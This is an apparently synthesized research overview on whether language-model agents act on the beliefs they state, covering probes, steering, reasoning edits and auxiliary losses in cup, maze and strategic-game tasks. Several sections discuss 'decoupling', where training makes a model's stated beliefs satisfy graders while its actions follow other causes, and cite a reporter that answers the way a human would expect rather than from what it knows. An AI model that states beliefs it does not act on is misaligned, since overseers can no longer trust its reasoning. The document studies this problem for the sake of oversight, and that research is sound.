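# Supervising a model's stated beliefs separately from its actions

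## Beliefs a model states, beliefs it holds and beliefs it acts on

People who train an AI system can reward both its actions and the beliefs it states. Supervising stated beliefs means scoring the system's statements about the world against the truth, the evidence or a person's judgement, then adjusting the system to make better-scoring statements more likely. Researchers hope that a system that states better beliefs will also act on better beliefs, and that its statements will show people the reasons for its actions. The risk is that the system learns to write statements that satisfy its graders but still chooses its actions by other means. Most recent work on the subject concerns language models, which are programs that generate text, and in particular agents, which are language models that take a series of actions, such as moves in a game, to reach a goal.

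### The four-cup task

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small search game to train agents to gather enough evidence before they answer. A red cylinder lies under one of four cups. The agent lifts a cup, then either lifts another or names a cup as its answer, which ends the game. Before each move, it lists in writing the cups it still considers possible. Suppose it finds a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3. It writes that cups 2 and 4 remain possible, but then answers "cup 4" without lifting either.

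The written line is correct, and the answer ignores it. A guess between two cups fails half the time, while one more lift would settle the matter, since an empty cup 2 is as informative as a full one. What did the agent believe when it answered? The word "belief" could refer to any of four things:

- The stated belief is what the model writes or says it takes to be true, here that cups 2 and 4 remain.
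- The decodable belief is what a simple classifier, called a probe, can read from the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process the text.
- The operative belief is the internal information that causes the action, so that changing it changes the action.
- The supported belief is the probability distribution that the evidence gathered so far justifies, which statisticians call the posterior. Here it puts one half on cup 2 and one half on cup 4.

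Any two of these can disagree, as the following cases from the same point in the game illustrate.

| Beliefs that disagree | After the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Stated and supported | The agent writes "cup 4", which rules out cup 2 without evidence, or "all", which keeps two cups it has already lifted. |
| Stated and decodable | The agent writes "cups 2, 4" while a probe reads cup 4 alone from its activations. |
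| Stated and operative | The agent writes "cups 2, 4", but an internal signal for cup 4 alone drives its answer. |
| Decodable and operative | A probe reads "cups 2, 4", but the agent always answers after two lifts, and altering the activations that the probe reads changes nothing. |
| Decodable and supported | The agent mistakes the green cylinder for the red one, and a probe reads cup 1. |
| Operative and supported | The agent acts as if certain of cup 4 when cup 2 is just as likely. |

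*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts part of this scheme into mathematical form. It separates the probability a model reports when asked, the subjective probability that drives its choices, and the true posterior. A decision maker can honestly report a badly calibrated belief, so that the report matches the subjective probability but both differ from the true posterior. A model can also report a probability, accurate or not, that has little to do with its decisions.

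The line between decodable and operative belief is easy to overlook, because a successful probe looks like a view into the model's mind. It shows that information is present, and the model may still make no use of it. Philosophers draw a similar line for people. On the representational view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, believing something takes more than having a representation of it somewhere in the head: the representation must play a belief-like role, for instance by being ready for use in planning. (Dispositional accounts start from the pattern of behaviour instead and treat the inner structure as incidental.)

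Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply the representational test to language models. They list accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects as marks of a belief-like representation. They also require what they call use, meaning that the model must draw on the representation when it produces its output. In one example, a model recommends a $50 record player over a $75 one because it is cheaper. A researcher then edits the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" so that they register as false. If the model now recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, that is evidence that it used the representation.

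A mismatch between a written line and an action needs careful reading too, because actions depend on wants as well as beliefs. Someone who expects rain may leave her umbrella at home if she likes getting wet. In the cup game, suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and each lift deducts c points. Guessing now earns 1/2 on average, and lifting one more cup before answering earns 1 − c. An agent that believes what it wrote should therefore guess whenever c is greater than 1/2. The answer "cup 4" is suspicious only when c is less than 1/2, and even then the fault may lie in how the agent turns a sound belief into a choice.

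In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a decision into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. They describe cases from a grid maze in which a model correctly reported, when questioned separately, that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way.

A model's stated beliefs and actions sometimes agree. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave language models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. In the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest well, and one stated probability achieved over 90% of that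 predictive performance. Weaker models were much less consistent. But Smolin and Wilder did not reward any model for its stated probabilities, and training with such rewards may stop those probabilities from matching the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues raise this possibility, warning that fine-tuning, meaning further training toward a narrower goal, could lead a model to state distorted probabilities.

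### How evidence determines a belief

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, gives an exact definition of the supported belief. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the simplest setting, the agent sees the complete state of its world, as a chess player sees the board, and the policy can assign an action to each state. The cup game is only partially observable because the closed cups look the same wherever the cylinder is, so the right move depends on what the agent saw earlier.

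Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, divide an agent into a state estimator and a policy. The state estimator updates a belief state after every action and observation, and the policy chooses the next action from that belief state. The belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The agent needs the full distribution to recognize when it is lost, although storing only the most probable state would be simpler. In their example, a robot in an office building is almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Because it is unsure which floor it is on, reading a sign on the wall is worth its time. Likewise, an agent that stored only "cup 4" would have no reason to lift cup 2.

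The estimator applies Bayes' rule. Let b(s) be the old probability of state s. The agent takes action a and observes o, and the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a moves the world from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o once the world is in s′. The divisor makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

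Lifting a cup does not move the cylinder, so in the cup game the sum is the old probability of s′. The agent multiplies each cup's old probability by the chance of what it saw if the cylinder were under that cup, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It starts with 1/4 on each cup. When it lifts cup 1, the chance of finding no red cylinder is 0 if the cylinder is there and 1 if it is under any other cup. After the agent finds cup 1 empty, the products are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 3/4. Dividing by 3/4 gives 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. After it finds cup 3 empty, the products are 0, 1/3, 0 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3, so the new belief is 0, 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

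When actions are unreliable, updating a belief changes the probabilities of the remaining possibilities as well as ruling some out. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a row of four squares with a goal on the third, where a move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent is equally likely to start on square 1, 2 or 4, which look identical. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for those squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is on square 4, though it can never completely rule out the other two.

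A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history, so the full record of past actions and observations would add no information about the current state. After two lifts, for instance, it doesn't matter which cup the agent lifted first. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) defines a summary as sufficient for a given quantity if one can compute that quantity from the summary without the history. In Sin and colleagues' version of the game, a correct answer loses value with each step, so an optimal agent needs to know the number of steps taken as well as the belief state.

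In the design of Kaelbling and colleagues, the action depends on the belief because the belief is the policy's only input. A language model's design doesn't guarantee this. The same network generates both the belief line and the action, and the action depends on the stated belief only if the network has learned to use it.

### Why reward beliefs apart from actions?

The usual training signal for an agent like this one is an outcome reward, say 1 for naming the right cup and 0 for naming a wrong one. Suppose the cylinder is under cup 4. An agent that guesses "cup 4" after two lifts earns the same reward as one that checks cup 2 first, so training reinforces the guess as well as the search. Over many games, though, the guess succeeds half the time, while the extra lift leads to the right answer every time (if the agent reads what it sees correctly). The average reward therefore favours lifting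 unless delay is heavily penalised, so in principle Sin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an outcome reward cannot teach an agent when to commit to an answer. But the agent has to detect this difference from rewards that depend heavily on luck.

Outcome rewards are also sparse, since a long game yields one number at the end. Some training methods give every move in a game the same credit, so identical moves can get opposite scores. If two agents both begin by lifting cups 1 and 3, and then one guesses right and the other guesses wrong, the lifts count as good moves in the first game and bad moves in the second. A stated belief can be scored at every turn, and the score need not depend on luck. After these two lifts, the evidence supports "cups 2, 4" wherever the cylinder is. An agent that states "cup 4" may turn out to be right, but it had no grounds for that belief.

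Yamin and colleagues illustrate the problem for oversight with a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may count each question as a burden on the patient. A developer would fix these faults differently but cannot tell from the outcome which one is responsible. The agent's stated probability for the diagnosis would help distinguish them if the agent based its decision on that probability.

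### What can change when training rewards a statement

Whether that proviso survives training is the central question. An action reward is a training signal computed from what the model does or from the outcome, and a belief reward is one computed from its stated belief. In a simple arrangement the developer adds them together:

total reward = action reward + λ × belief reward

The number λ sets how much the statement counts. The belief reward for a given turn depends only on the statement, not on the action that follows, so it can affect the action only indirectly. The same network weights produce the statement and the action, so an adjustment that improves one may alter the other. The model can also read its own statement before it acts. Neither route is certain to work, so the question is under what conditions training that changes the stated belief also changes the operative belief.

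Training may improve both the agent's stated beliefs and its actions. Before training, the agent loses track of which cups it has lifted, writes "all" and guesses. Afterwards it keeps track, writes "cups 2, 4" and lifts cup 2, because it also uses the improved record to choose its action.

Another possibility, called decoupling, is that only the statement improves. The agent learns to write "cups 2, 4" but still answers "cup 4", perhaps because a habit of answering after two lifts controls the choice. An overseer who relies on the written lines is then worse off than before, because the lines have become more convincing but explain the agent's behaviour no better.

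The agent's actions may also come to follow its stated belief, whether or not that belief is right. Such an agent lifts another cup whenever its line names several cups and answers whenever its line names one. As long as the line is accurate, it behaves like an agent whose beliefs have improved throughout. The difference shows when it writes "cup 4" before examining cup 2 and then answers at once. People can predict this agent's actions from its lines, but it also acts on any errors in them.

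A researcher cannot tell which of these outcomes has occurred from accurate statements alone, or from agreement between statements and actions. The researcher needs cases in which the statement and the evidence call for different actions, or an experiment that changes the statement and checks whether the action changes to match.

Three bodies of research are relevant here. In reinforcement learning, work such as *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) seeks internal representations that encode the belief state, and later methods reward the beliefs an agent writes down. Research on faithfulness examines whether the reasoning a language model writes before its answer reflects the computation that produced the answer. Okcu and colleagues note that it need not. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem of training a reporter, a component that answers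 questions about what a model knows. The reporter should answer from the model's knowledge, but it could instead give the answer a human observer would reach from the visible evidence.

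## How to measure whether a belief drives an action

Researchers can study the beliefs behind a model's action by asking the model, training a probe on its activations, or changing its text or activations to see whether the action changes. A correct answer shows that the model can produce the information when asked. A successful probe shows that the information was present when the model acted. Only changing the text or activations tests whether the information affected the action, and the result depends heavily on what the researchers change and how.

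### Asking the model

Okcu and colleagues questioned an agent in a maze, where its answers are easy to check. The maze is a 9-by-9 grid with a key, a goal, and a locked door on the way to it. At each step, the agent sees the whole grid as text and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier moves. It reasons in writing and then moves left, right, up or down. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and it made 3,194 decisions over 200 games. Because the agent sees the whole grid, it always has enough evidence to be certain of the true state, so a false belief means it has misread the map.

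The researchers wrote 38 questions, such as whether the cell to the left is a wall and whether moving up would hit one. In 33 positions chosen to study failures, the model was right about neighbouring walls 93.9% of the time. It was right about whether the key was next to it 67.4% of the time when the researchers took its single most likely answer, and 97.0% of the time when they sampled ten answers and took the most common.

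Asking has a more basic weakness: each question starts a new run of the model, so the model may work out an answer that it hadn't worked out when it chose its move. In the three cases where it moved towards a cell that it correctly reported as blocked, it may have worked out that the cell was blocked and moved anyway, or it may have worked this out only when asked. The researchers therefore kept the answers out of their main measure of how well actions fit beliefs.

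### Probing the activations

A probe avoids this problem because it uses activations from the run that produced the action. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score for each possibility. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the right answer, without changing the model, and then test it on new cases. (They have used the same method on small reinforcement-learning agents.)

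*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared probes with direct questions in three kinds of game. It used gpt-oss-20b and two larger models with public weights, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and a table in the prompt gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model must infer from earlier rounds. The other games are a form of poker, in which the model must infer an opponent's card, and The Chameleon, in which players who share a secret word try to identify the player who doesn't know it.

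Probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers measured how closely the activations matched the model's representation of each candidate word instead of training a probe.

In the maze, asking the model worked better than using probes. In the 15 positions Okcu and colleagues tested, the model answered every question about adjacent walls correctly, while probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Asking probably worked better here because the model can look at the map again when asked about a wall, whereas to report an opponent's strategy, it has to make an inference from many rounds and put the result into numbers.

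A probe might also make the inference itself instead of reading it from the model. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, such as payoffs and past moves. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to the frequency of the opponent's past moves. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. The probe did well above chance at this, so the model itself had done some of the inference.

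The decoded beliefs still drifted away from what the evidence supported. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in these beliefs with the change Bayes' rule requires. In the two-choice games, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama 3.1 70B's later changes were too small for the new evidence.

### Comparing the action with the decoded belief

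Once researchers have decoded a belief and know how much each outcome is worth to the model, they can work out which action the belief favours and what the model lost by choosing another. Okcu and colleagues estimated these values with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the values that make the observed choices most likely.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and let E be the average over the possible states, weighted by the decoded belief. Expected regret is the average amount by which the chosen action a falls short of the best action for each state:

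expected regret = E[maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

It splits into two parts, R and I:

R = maxₐ′ E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[Q(s, a′)]

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its belief. I is the value of perfect information, the extra value the agent could expect if it learned the true state before choosing.

After two lifts in the cup game, the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. If a correct answer earns 1 point and another lift deducts 0.1, answering "cup 4" earns 0.5 on average, lifting cup 2 first earns 0.9, and an agent that already knew the right cup would earn 1. For the answer "cup 4", R is therefore 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and I is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so expected regret is 0.5. If a lift deducted 0.6 instead, guessing would be just as risky but would be the best choice given the belief,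 so R would be 0 and I would be 0.5.

Okcu and colleagues built a similar example for the maze, with nine possible positions. Moving right has an expected value of 2.47, the best single move has 3.95, and choosing after learning the position has 5.34. R is therefore 1.48 (3.95 − 2.47) and I is 1.39 (5.34 − 3.95), which add up to 2.87.

They then compared the model's moves after reasoning with its moves when forced to answer immediately. Entropy in this table measures how widely the decoded belief spreads over possible states.

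| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. The pattern also held in states not used to train the probes, where R fell from 0.316 to 0.199. But R could fall for other reasons, such as a vaguer belief, which can lower it automatically. If an agent in the cup game thinks all four cups are equally likely and has to guess, every guess is equally good, so R is 0 whichever cup it names.

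The values are another source of doubt. The researchers estimated them separately before and after reasoning, from the same actions they were trying to assess. The estimates predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for picking one of the four moves at random. If the estimated values fit the actions better after reasoning, R will tend to be smaller even if the model uses its beliefs no more than before.

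The rise in entropy also doesn't necessarily mean that the model became less certain of the agent's position. The probe's best guess at that position was exactly right in 34.8% of new cases before the model reasoned and only 13.1% afterward. But the probe used the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the action. By then the model may have been mainly representing its answer, and it could still use the map earlier in the text.

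The payoffs were in the prompt, so Sobotka and colleagues did not have to estimate values. For each two-choice game, they calculated which action had the higher expected payoff under the decoded belief. Taking that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's own play got only 34.4% of the way from random choice to the best possible play. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

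The 95% figure includes gains of any size. The researchers scored the model's play by the probabilities it gave to A and B, so any probability on the worse action counts as a loss. They reached the same overall conclusion when they scored only the model's most likely action.

A larger problem is that many of these losses can't come from ignoring a belief about the opponent. The payoffs were random, so in about half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A player needs no belief about the opponent in these games, yet a 95% rate means the models lost value in most of them too. One cause was that Llama 3.1 70B preferred the letter A, even when B was listed first. The payoff gap is therefore good evidence that the models chose badly, but weaker evidence that they failed to use what they knew about their opponents.

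The gap was also much smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model that OpenAI released in March 2026. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't examine its activations, so they asked it for its beliefs. Acting on those stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

### When the action settles

Comparing decisions before and after reasoning does not show when the model settles on a move. To find out, Okcu and colleagues took 1,276 decisions, interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points in each, added text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each move. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

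The preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the reasoning also contained an identifiable sentence in which the model settled on its move. The preferred move had almost always stopped changing before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. Forcing an answer would therefore reveal the decision well before someone reading the reasoning would see it.

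When the model changed its preferred move, the accuracy of its stated beliefs rarely changed too. The researchers asked the model six questions about the neighbouring walls, the key and the door at various points in its reasoning. In the decisions they tested this way, the preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those times did any answer go from right to wrong or wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

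This suggests that something other than these beliefs drove the changes. It might still have been a belief, because none of the six questions asked about the route to the goal. A model could know where every neighbouring wall is and still change its belief about which way around them is shorter. The answers did carry some information about the model's next move, since adding them to a statistical predictor improved its forecasts of when the model would abandon a best move.

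### Changing the text

Changing the model's written reasoning had a large effect on its choice of move in the maze. Okcu and colleagues paired the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. When forced to answer, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move on that map.

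A single sentence was often enough. The researchers added a line saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, the model always switched to the move named in the line, and even at 0.95 or above it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. (Other researchers test written reasoning by planting hints in the prompt or cutting the reasoning short.)

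These experiments show that the text affects the action, but the added sentence was a recommendation, not a claim about the maze. To test whether a belief affects the action, a researcher could insert a false statement that the cell above is a wall, then check whether the model stops moving up.

Sobotka and colleagues came closer to such a test when they wrote the decoded belief about the opponent or the hidden information into the prompt. The models' action probabilities changed substantially, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. So a stated belief can strongly affect a model's action without leading the model to the action the belief supports.

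### Changing the activations

Researchers change activations mainly by steering, which adds a chosen vector to them, or by patching, which replaces them with activations from another run. Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so researchers compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size.

Okcu and colleagues edited the activations at about the last 12 tokens of reasoning. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from a decision that favoured another move produced the other move in 20.8% of cases.

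Text edits had far larger effects, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers chose these tokens because a readout trained on them could predict how decided the model was, not what it believed about the maze. The reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens, and the edits at these tokens left the rest of it intact for the model to draw on. The researchers acknowledge that the weak results do not rule out that the model used the information at those tokens.

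Sobotka and colleagues targeted beliefs more directly by adding a probe's weights to the model's activations, for instance to make the model represent the opponent as more likely to play A. They checked whether the model's action probabilities moved closer to those it showed when the opponent really did play that way. This happened in about 70% of trials in the two-choice games, where chance would give 50%. The result was close to chance for gpt-oss-20b in poker and for the models in The Chameleon. They concluded that these beliefs have only a weak causal influence on actions.

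Two other studies from 2026 are more favourable. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, set up conflicts between two answers. For example, they might tell a model that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital, so that Paris and New York compete as the model reasons. To see which answer an activation represented, they inserted it into a separate prompt and checked which city the model described.

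The intervention repeatedly added an activation representing the answer the model had not chosen while the model reasoned. It counted as a success if the gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction, even if the final answer stayed the same. Success rates ranged from 66.7% to 85.4% across two models and two tasks, and chance was again 50%.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs that have an exact mathematical definition. They showed six language models long sequences of letters produced by hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a letter at each move. To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer has to track the probability of each hidden state. Linear probes recovered these probabilities with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99,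 where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then fitted a map in the opposite direction, from beliefs to activations, and used it to insert the activations that a different belief would produce. When they did this in later layers, the model's prediction moved towards the one that belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not move it towards that prediction.

### Why the results differ

The two groups' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Sobotka and colleagues call the influence of beliefs weak, although they report success in about 70% of trials in their simplest games. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive actions, based on success rates between 67% and 85%. Both groups counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, however small, so these rates don't measure how often the model changed its decision.

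The tasks also differ in how much the model must do to get from belief to action. In the question about France, the belief is a representation of a city and the action is to name that city, so the added activation may simply make the name more likely. In the letter sequences, a fixed linear formula converts the belief into probabilities for the next letter, and language models are trained to predict the next token. Balcells and colleagues note that their edits may have worked only through the part of the belief that determines the next letter.

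In a two-choice game, the model has to combine its belief about the opponent with the payoffs. The same belief can favour action A under one payoff table and action B under another, so a model might adopt the inserted belief and still miscalculate which action it supports.

The method of steering probably matters too. A probe's weights show how to detect a belief, which is different from how the activations change when the belief changes. Suppose one activation contains a belief signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. A real change in the belief would alter only the first activation, but adding the probe's weights would raise the first and also lower the second.

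Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured this effect in three models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They compared steering with the best probe to steering with the mean difference, which is the average activation when a concept is present minus the average when it is absent. They adjusted the steering strengths so that both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For positive and negative sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

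Restricting probes to activation patterns with large effects on later layers can make them better for steering. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), this improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but lowered median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Sobotka and colleagues steered with probe weights, so they may have underestimated how much the models' beliefs affect their actions. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues avoided this problem by using activations the model itself had produced, and Balcells and colleagues avoided it by using a map from beliefs to activations. But choosing a better vector doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In small experiments in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), seven ways of choosing a vector, including the mean difference, all failed to change outputs in the intended direction.

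The studies differ in both task and method, so their results can't show how much each contributes. Repeating the two-choice games with a map from beliefs to activations would help separate the two. If the models then reliably switched to the action that the inserted belief supports, the original choice of vector would be the main explanation. If they still didn't, the problem would more likely be in turning the belief into a choice.

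### Does the probe find the belief that governs the action?

Steering may also be weak because the probe captures only part of a larger representation that governs the action, a possibility Sobotka and colleagues discuss. Changing that part would then have little effect even if the model acted faithfully on the full representation.

They reply that the model would still be failing to turn beliefs into actions if the representation that governs its action left out accurate information it could easily use. Each component of these models begins by applying a linear calculation to the activations it receives, so the rest of the network can easily use information that a linear probe can find. In the two-choice games, the model then only needs to compare two expected payoffs. They add that their payoff comparison involved no steering, so it holds even if the probe found the wrong representation.

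The reply supports the claim that useful information went unused, at least in games where the best action depends on the opponent. But it relies on defining an internal belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it. This decodable belief can be accurate while the operative belief is wrong. The action may then fit the operative belief, and training that made the probe's reading more accurate would not change the action unless it also changed the operative belief.

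## Training hidden layers to predict the state of the world

A probe reads a belief from a model without changing the model. If the probe's errors are also used to update the model, the model learns to carry the information the probe predicts. Researchers call this an auxiliary loss, and they used it to train game-playing agents years before they began scoring the beliefs that language models write. An auxiliary loss can put an accurate belief into the layers that feed the policy, but it doesn't require the policy to act on that belief. Whether the policy does so depends on the task and the reward.

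### How an auxiliary loss works

An agent of this kind has three parts. A shared network turns everything the agent has seen and done into a list of numbers, the shared layer. A policy head turns that list into a probability for each action. A belief head turns the same list into a prediction, such as a probability for each cup. Training reduces a number called the loss, which here has two terms:

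total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × prediction loss

The reinforcement-learning loss falls as well-rewarded actions become more likely. The prediction loss, again weighted by λ, falls as the belief head gives more probability to the right answer.

For every weight in the network, training computes a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. It then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that has no influence on a loss gets no gradient from it, so the two losses reach different parts of the agent:

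| Part of the agent | Reinforcement-learning loss | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | adjusts it | adjusts it |
| Policy head | adjusts it | no effect |
| Belief head | no effect | adjusts it |

Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* that the prediction loss affects the policy head only indirectly, through the shared network. It changes the policy head's inputs but not its weights. In one version of their experiments, they blocked the reinforcement-learning gradient from the shared network, so that only the prediction loss trained it. These agents still outperformed a standard agent trained entirely on reward. Features learned from prediction can therefore support good play, provided that reward trains a policy head to use them.

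*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) helped bring the method into modern reinforcement learning. The agent learned to navigate three-dimensional mazes while learning to change parts of its view and to predict whether its next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Its average score was 87% of a human expert's, compared with 54% for the same kind of agent without the extra tasks, and it learned about ten times faster. The reward predictor served only to shape the shared features, and the agent never used its predictions to choose a move.

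### A perfect belief that the policy ignores

In a small version of the cup game, the shared layer could have just two units. Unit 1 is 1 if the evidence settles where the red cylinder is, and 0 otherwise. Unit 2 is 1 if the agent has lifted at least two cups, and 0 otherwise. The network decides only whether to lift another cup or answer, and ordinary code names a cup that is still possible. Training has produced these two heads:

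- The belief head reports "location known" when unit 1 is 1, and gives unit 2 a weight of zero.
- The policy head answers when unit 2 is 1, and gives unit 1 a weight of zero.

The belief is right in every position, so the prediction loss is zero, yet the agent always answers after two lifts. As before, a correct answer earns 1 point and each lift deducts 0.1. The agent finds the cylinder in half of its games and guesses between two cups in the rest, so it is right 75% of the time and earns 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 on average. A policy that used unit 1 would lift cups until it knew the location, which would take 2.25 lifts on average. It would always be right and would earn 1 − 0.225 = 0.775 on average.

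Increasing λ would not help, because the prediction loss is zero and so has zero gradient. Even if the belief were imperfect, correcting it would change only unit 1, which the policy head does not use.

Training on reward can still fix this fault. The policy head's weight on unit 1 is zero, but the gradient for that weight can be nonzero. If the agent sometimes answers after one lift, those answers earn reward when unit 1 is 1, and training raises the weight. This correction weakens if the policy has settled on one habit and no longer tries anything else, or if the rewards depend mostly on luck. The agent then stays stuck with its current policy even though a better one exists.

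A network can also keep the two jobs separate while doing both as well as possible. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) studied networks with a shared layer and a separate output for each task. They proved that if a linear network's shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, some optimal solution gives each task the same output it would have if trained alone. Two units are therefore enough for two tasks. An agent might likewise have one copy of the state for its belief head and another for its policy. The copies would agree in training but could differ in new situations, and correcting the belief head's copy would not change the policy's.

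### What makes the policy likely to use the belief

One way to encourage sharing is to make the shared part of the model too small to hold two copies of the same information. Wu and colleagues conclude that information passes between tasks reliably only if the shared part is small, but that tasks start to harm each other if it is too small. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, bounds this trade-off by showing that the information a shared layer provides, summed over all tasks, cannot exceed the layer's capacity plus the overlap between the tasks' correct answers.

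Suppose the layer can carry only one bit. If the agent should answer exactly when the location is known, the belief and the right action are the same bit, so both heads can use it. If the right action depended on an unrelated coin toss, one bit could not carry all the information for both heads. Khan's theorem concerns prediction tasks, so it applies to a policy only by analogy. It also provides little reassurance about large language models, whose layers have thousands of units.

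Knowing the state must also help with the task. When each lift in the cup game deducts 0.6, the best policy is to guess immediately, so even a perfect belief about the cups doesn't increase the reward, and training on reward never strengthens the policy's connection to that belief.

Auxiliary losses help most when reward is too rare to teach a model to represent the state but frequent enough to teach the policy how to use that representation. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists providing a learning signal when reward is sparse as one of their main benefits. For example, *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that moves around a 9-by-9 grid but sees only a 5-by-5 window. The agent isn't told the goal and receives a single reward at the end if it reaches it.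 During training, a belief head predicts a short text giving the agent's position, the goal, the current subgoal, what the agent is carrying and whether its last action helped.

The researchers compared this agent with an otherwise identical one without the belief head on 60 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The two did equally well on the easiest tasks. The agent with the belief head did better on all the medium tasks and about 40% of the hard ones, and neither agent could solve the hardest. One would expect this pattern if the two losses teach different things. Easy tasks supply enough reward to teach both the state and the policy. On the hardest tasks, the agents probably succeed too rarely for the policy to learn to use knowledge of the state.

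### Predicting the true state or the next observation

Most of the labels in that study are privileged, meaning that they come from a simulator with access to facts hidden from the agent. The exception is the label for whether an action helped, which comes from the agent's own estimate of its prospects. Privileged labels are precise, but they exist only where a program has access to the true state.

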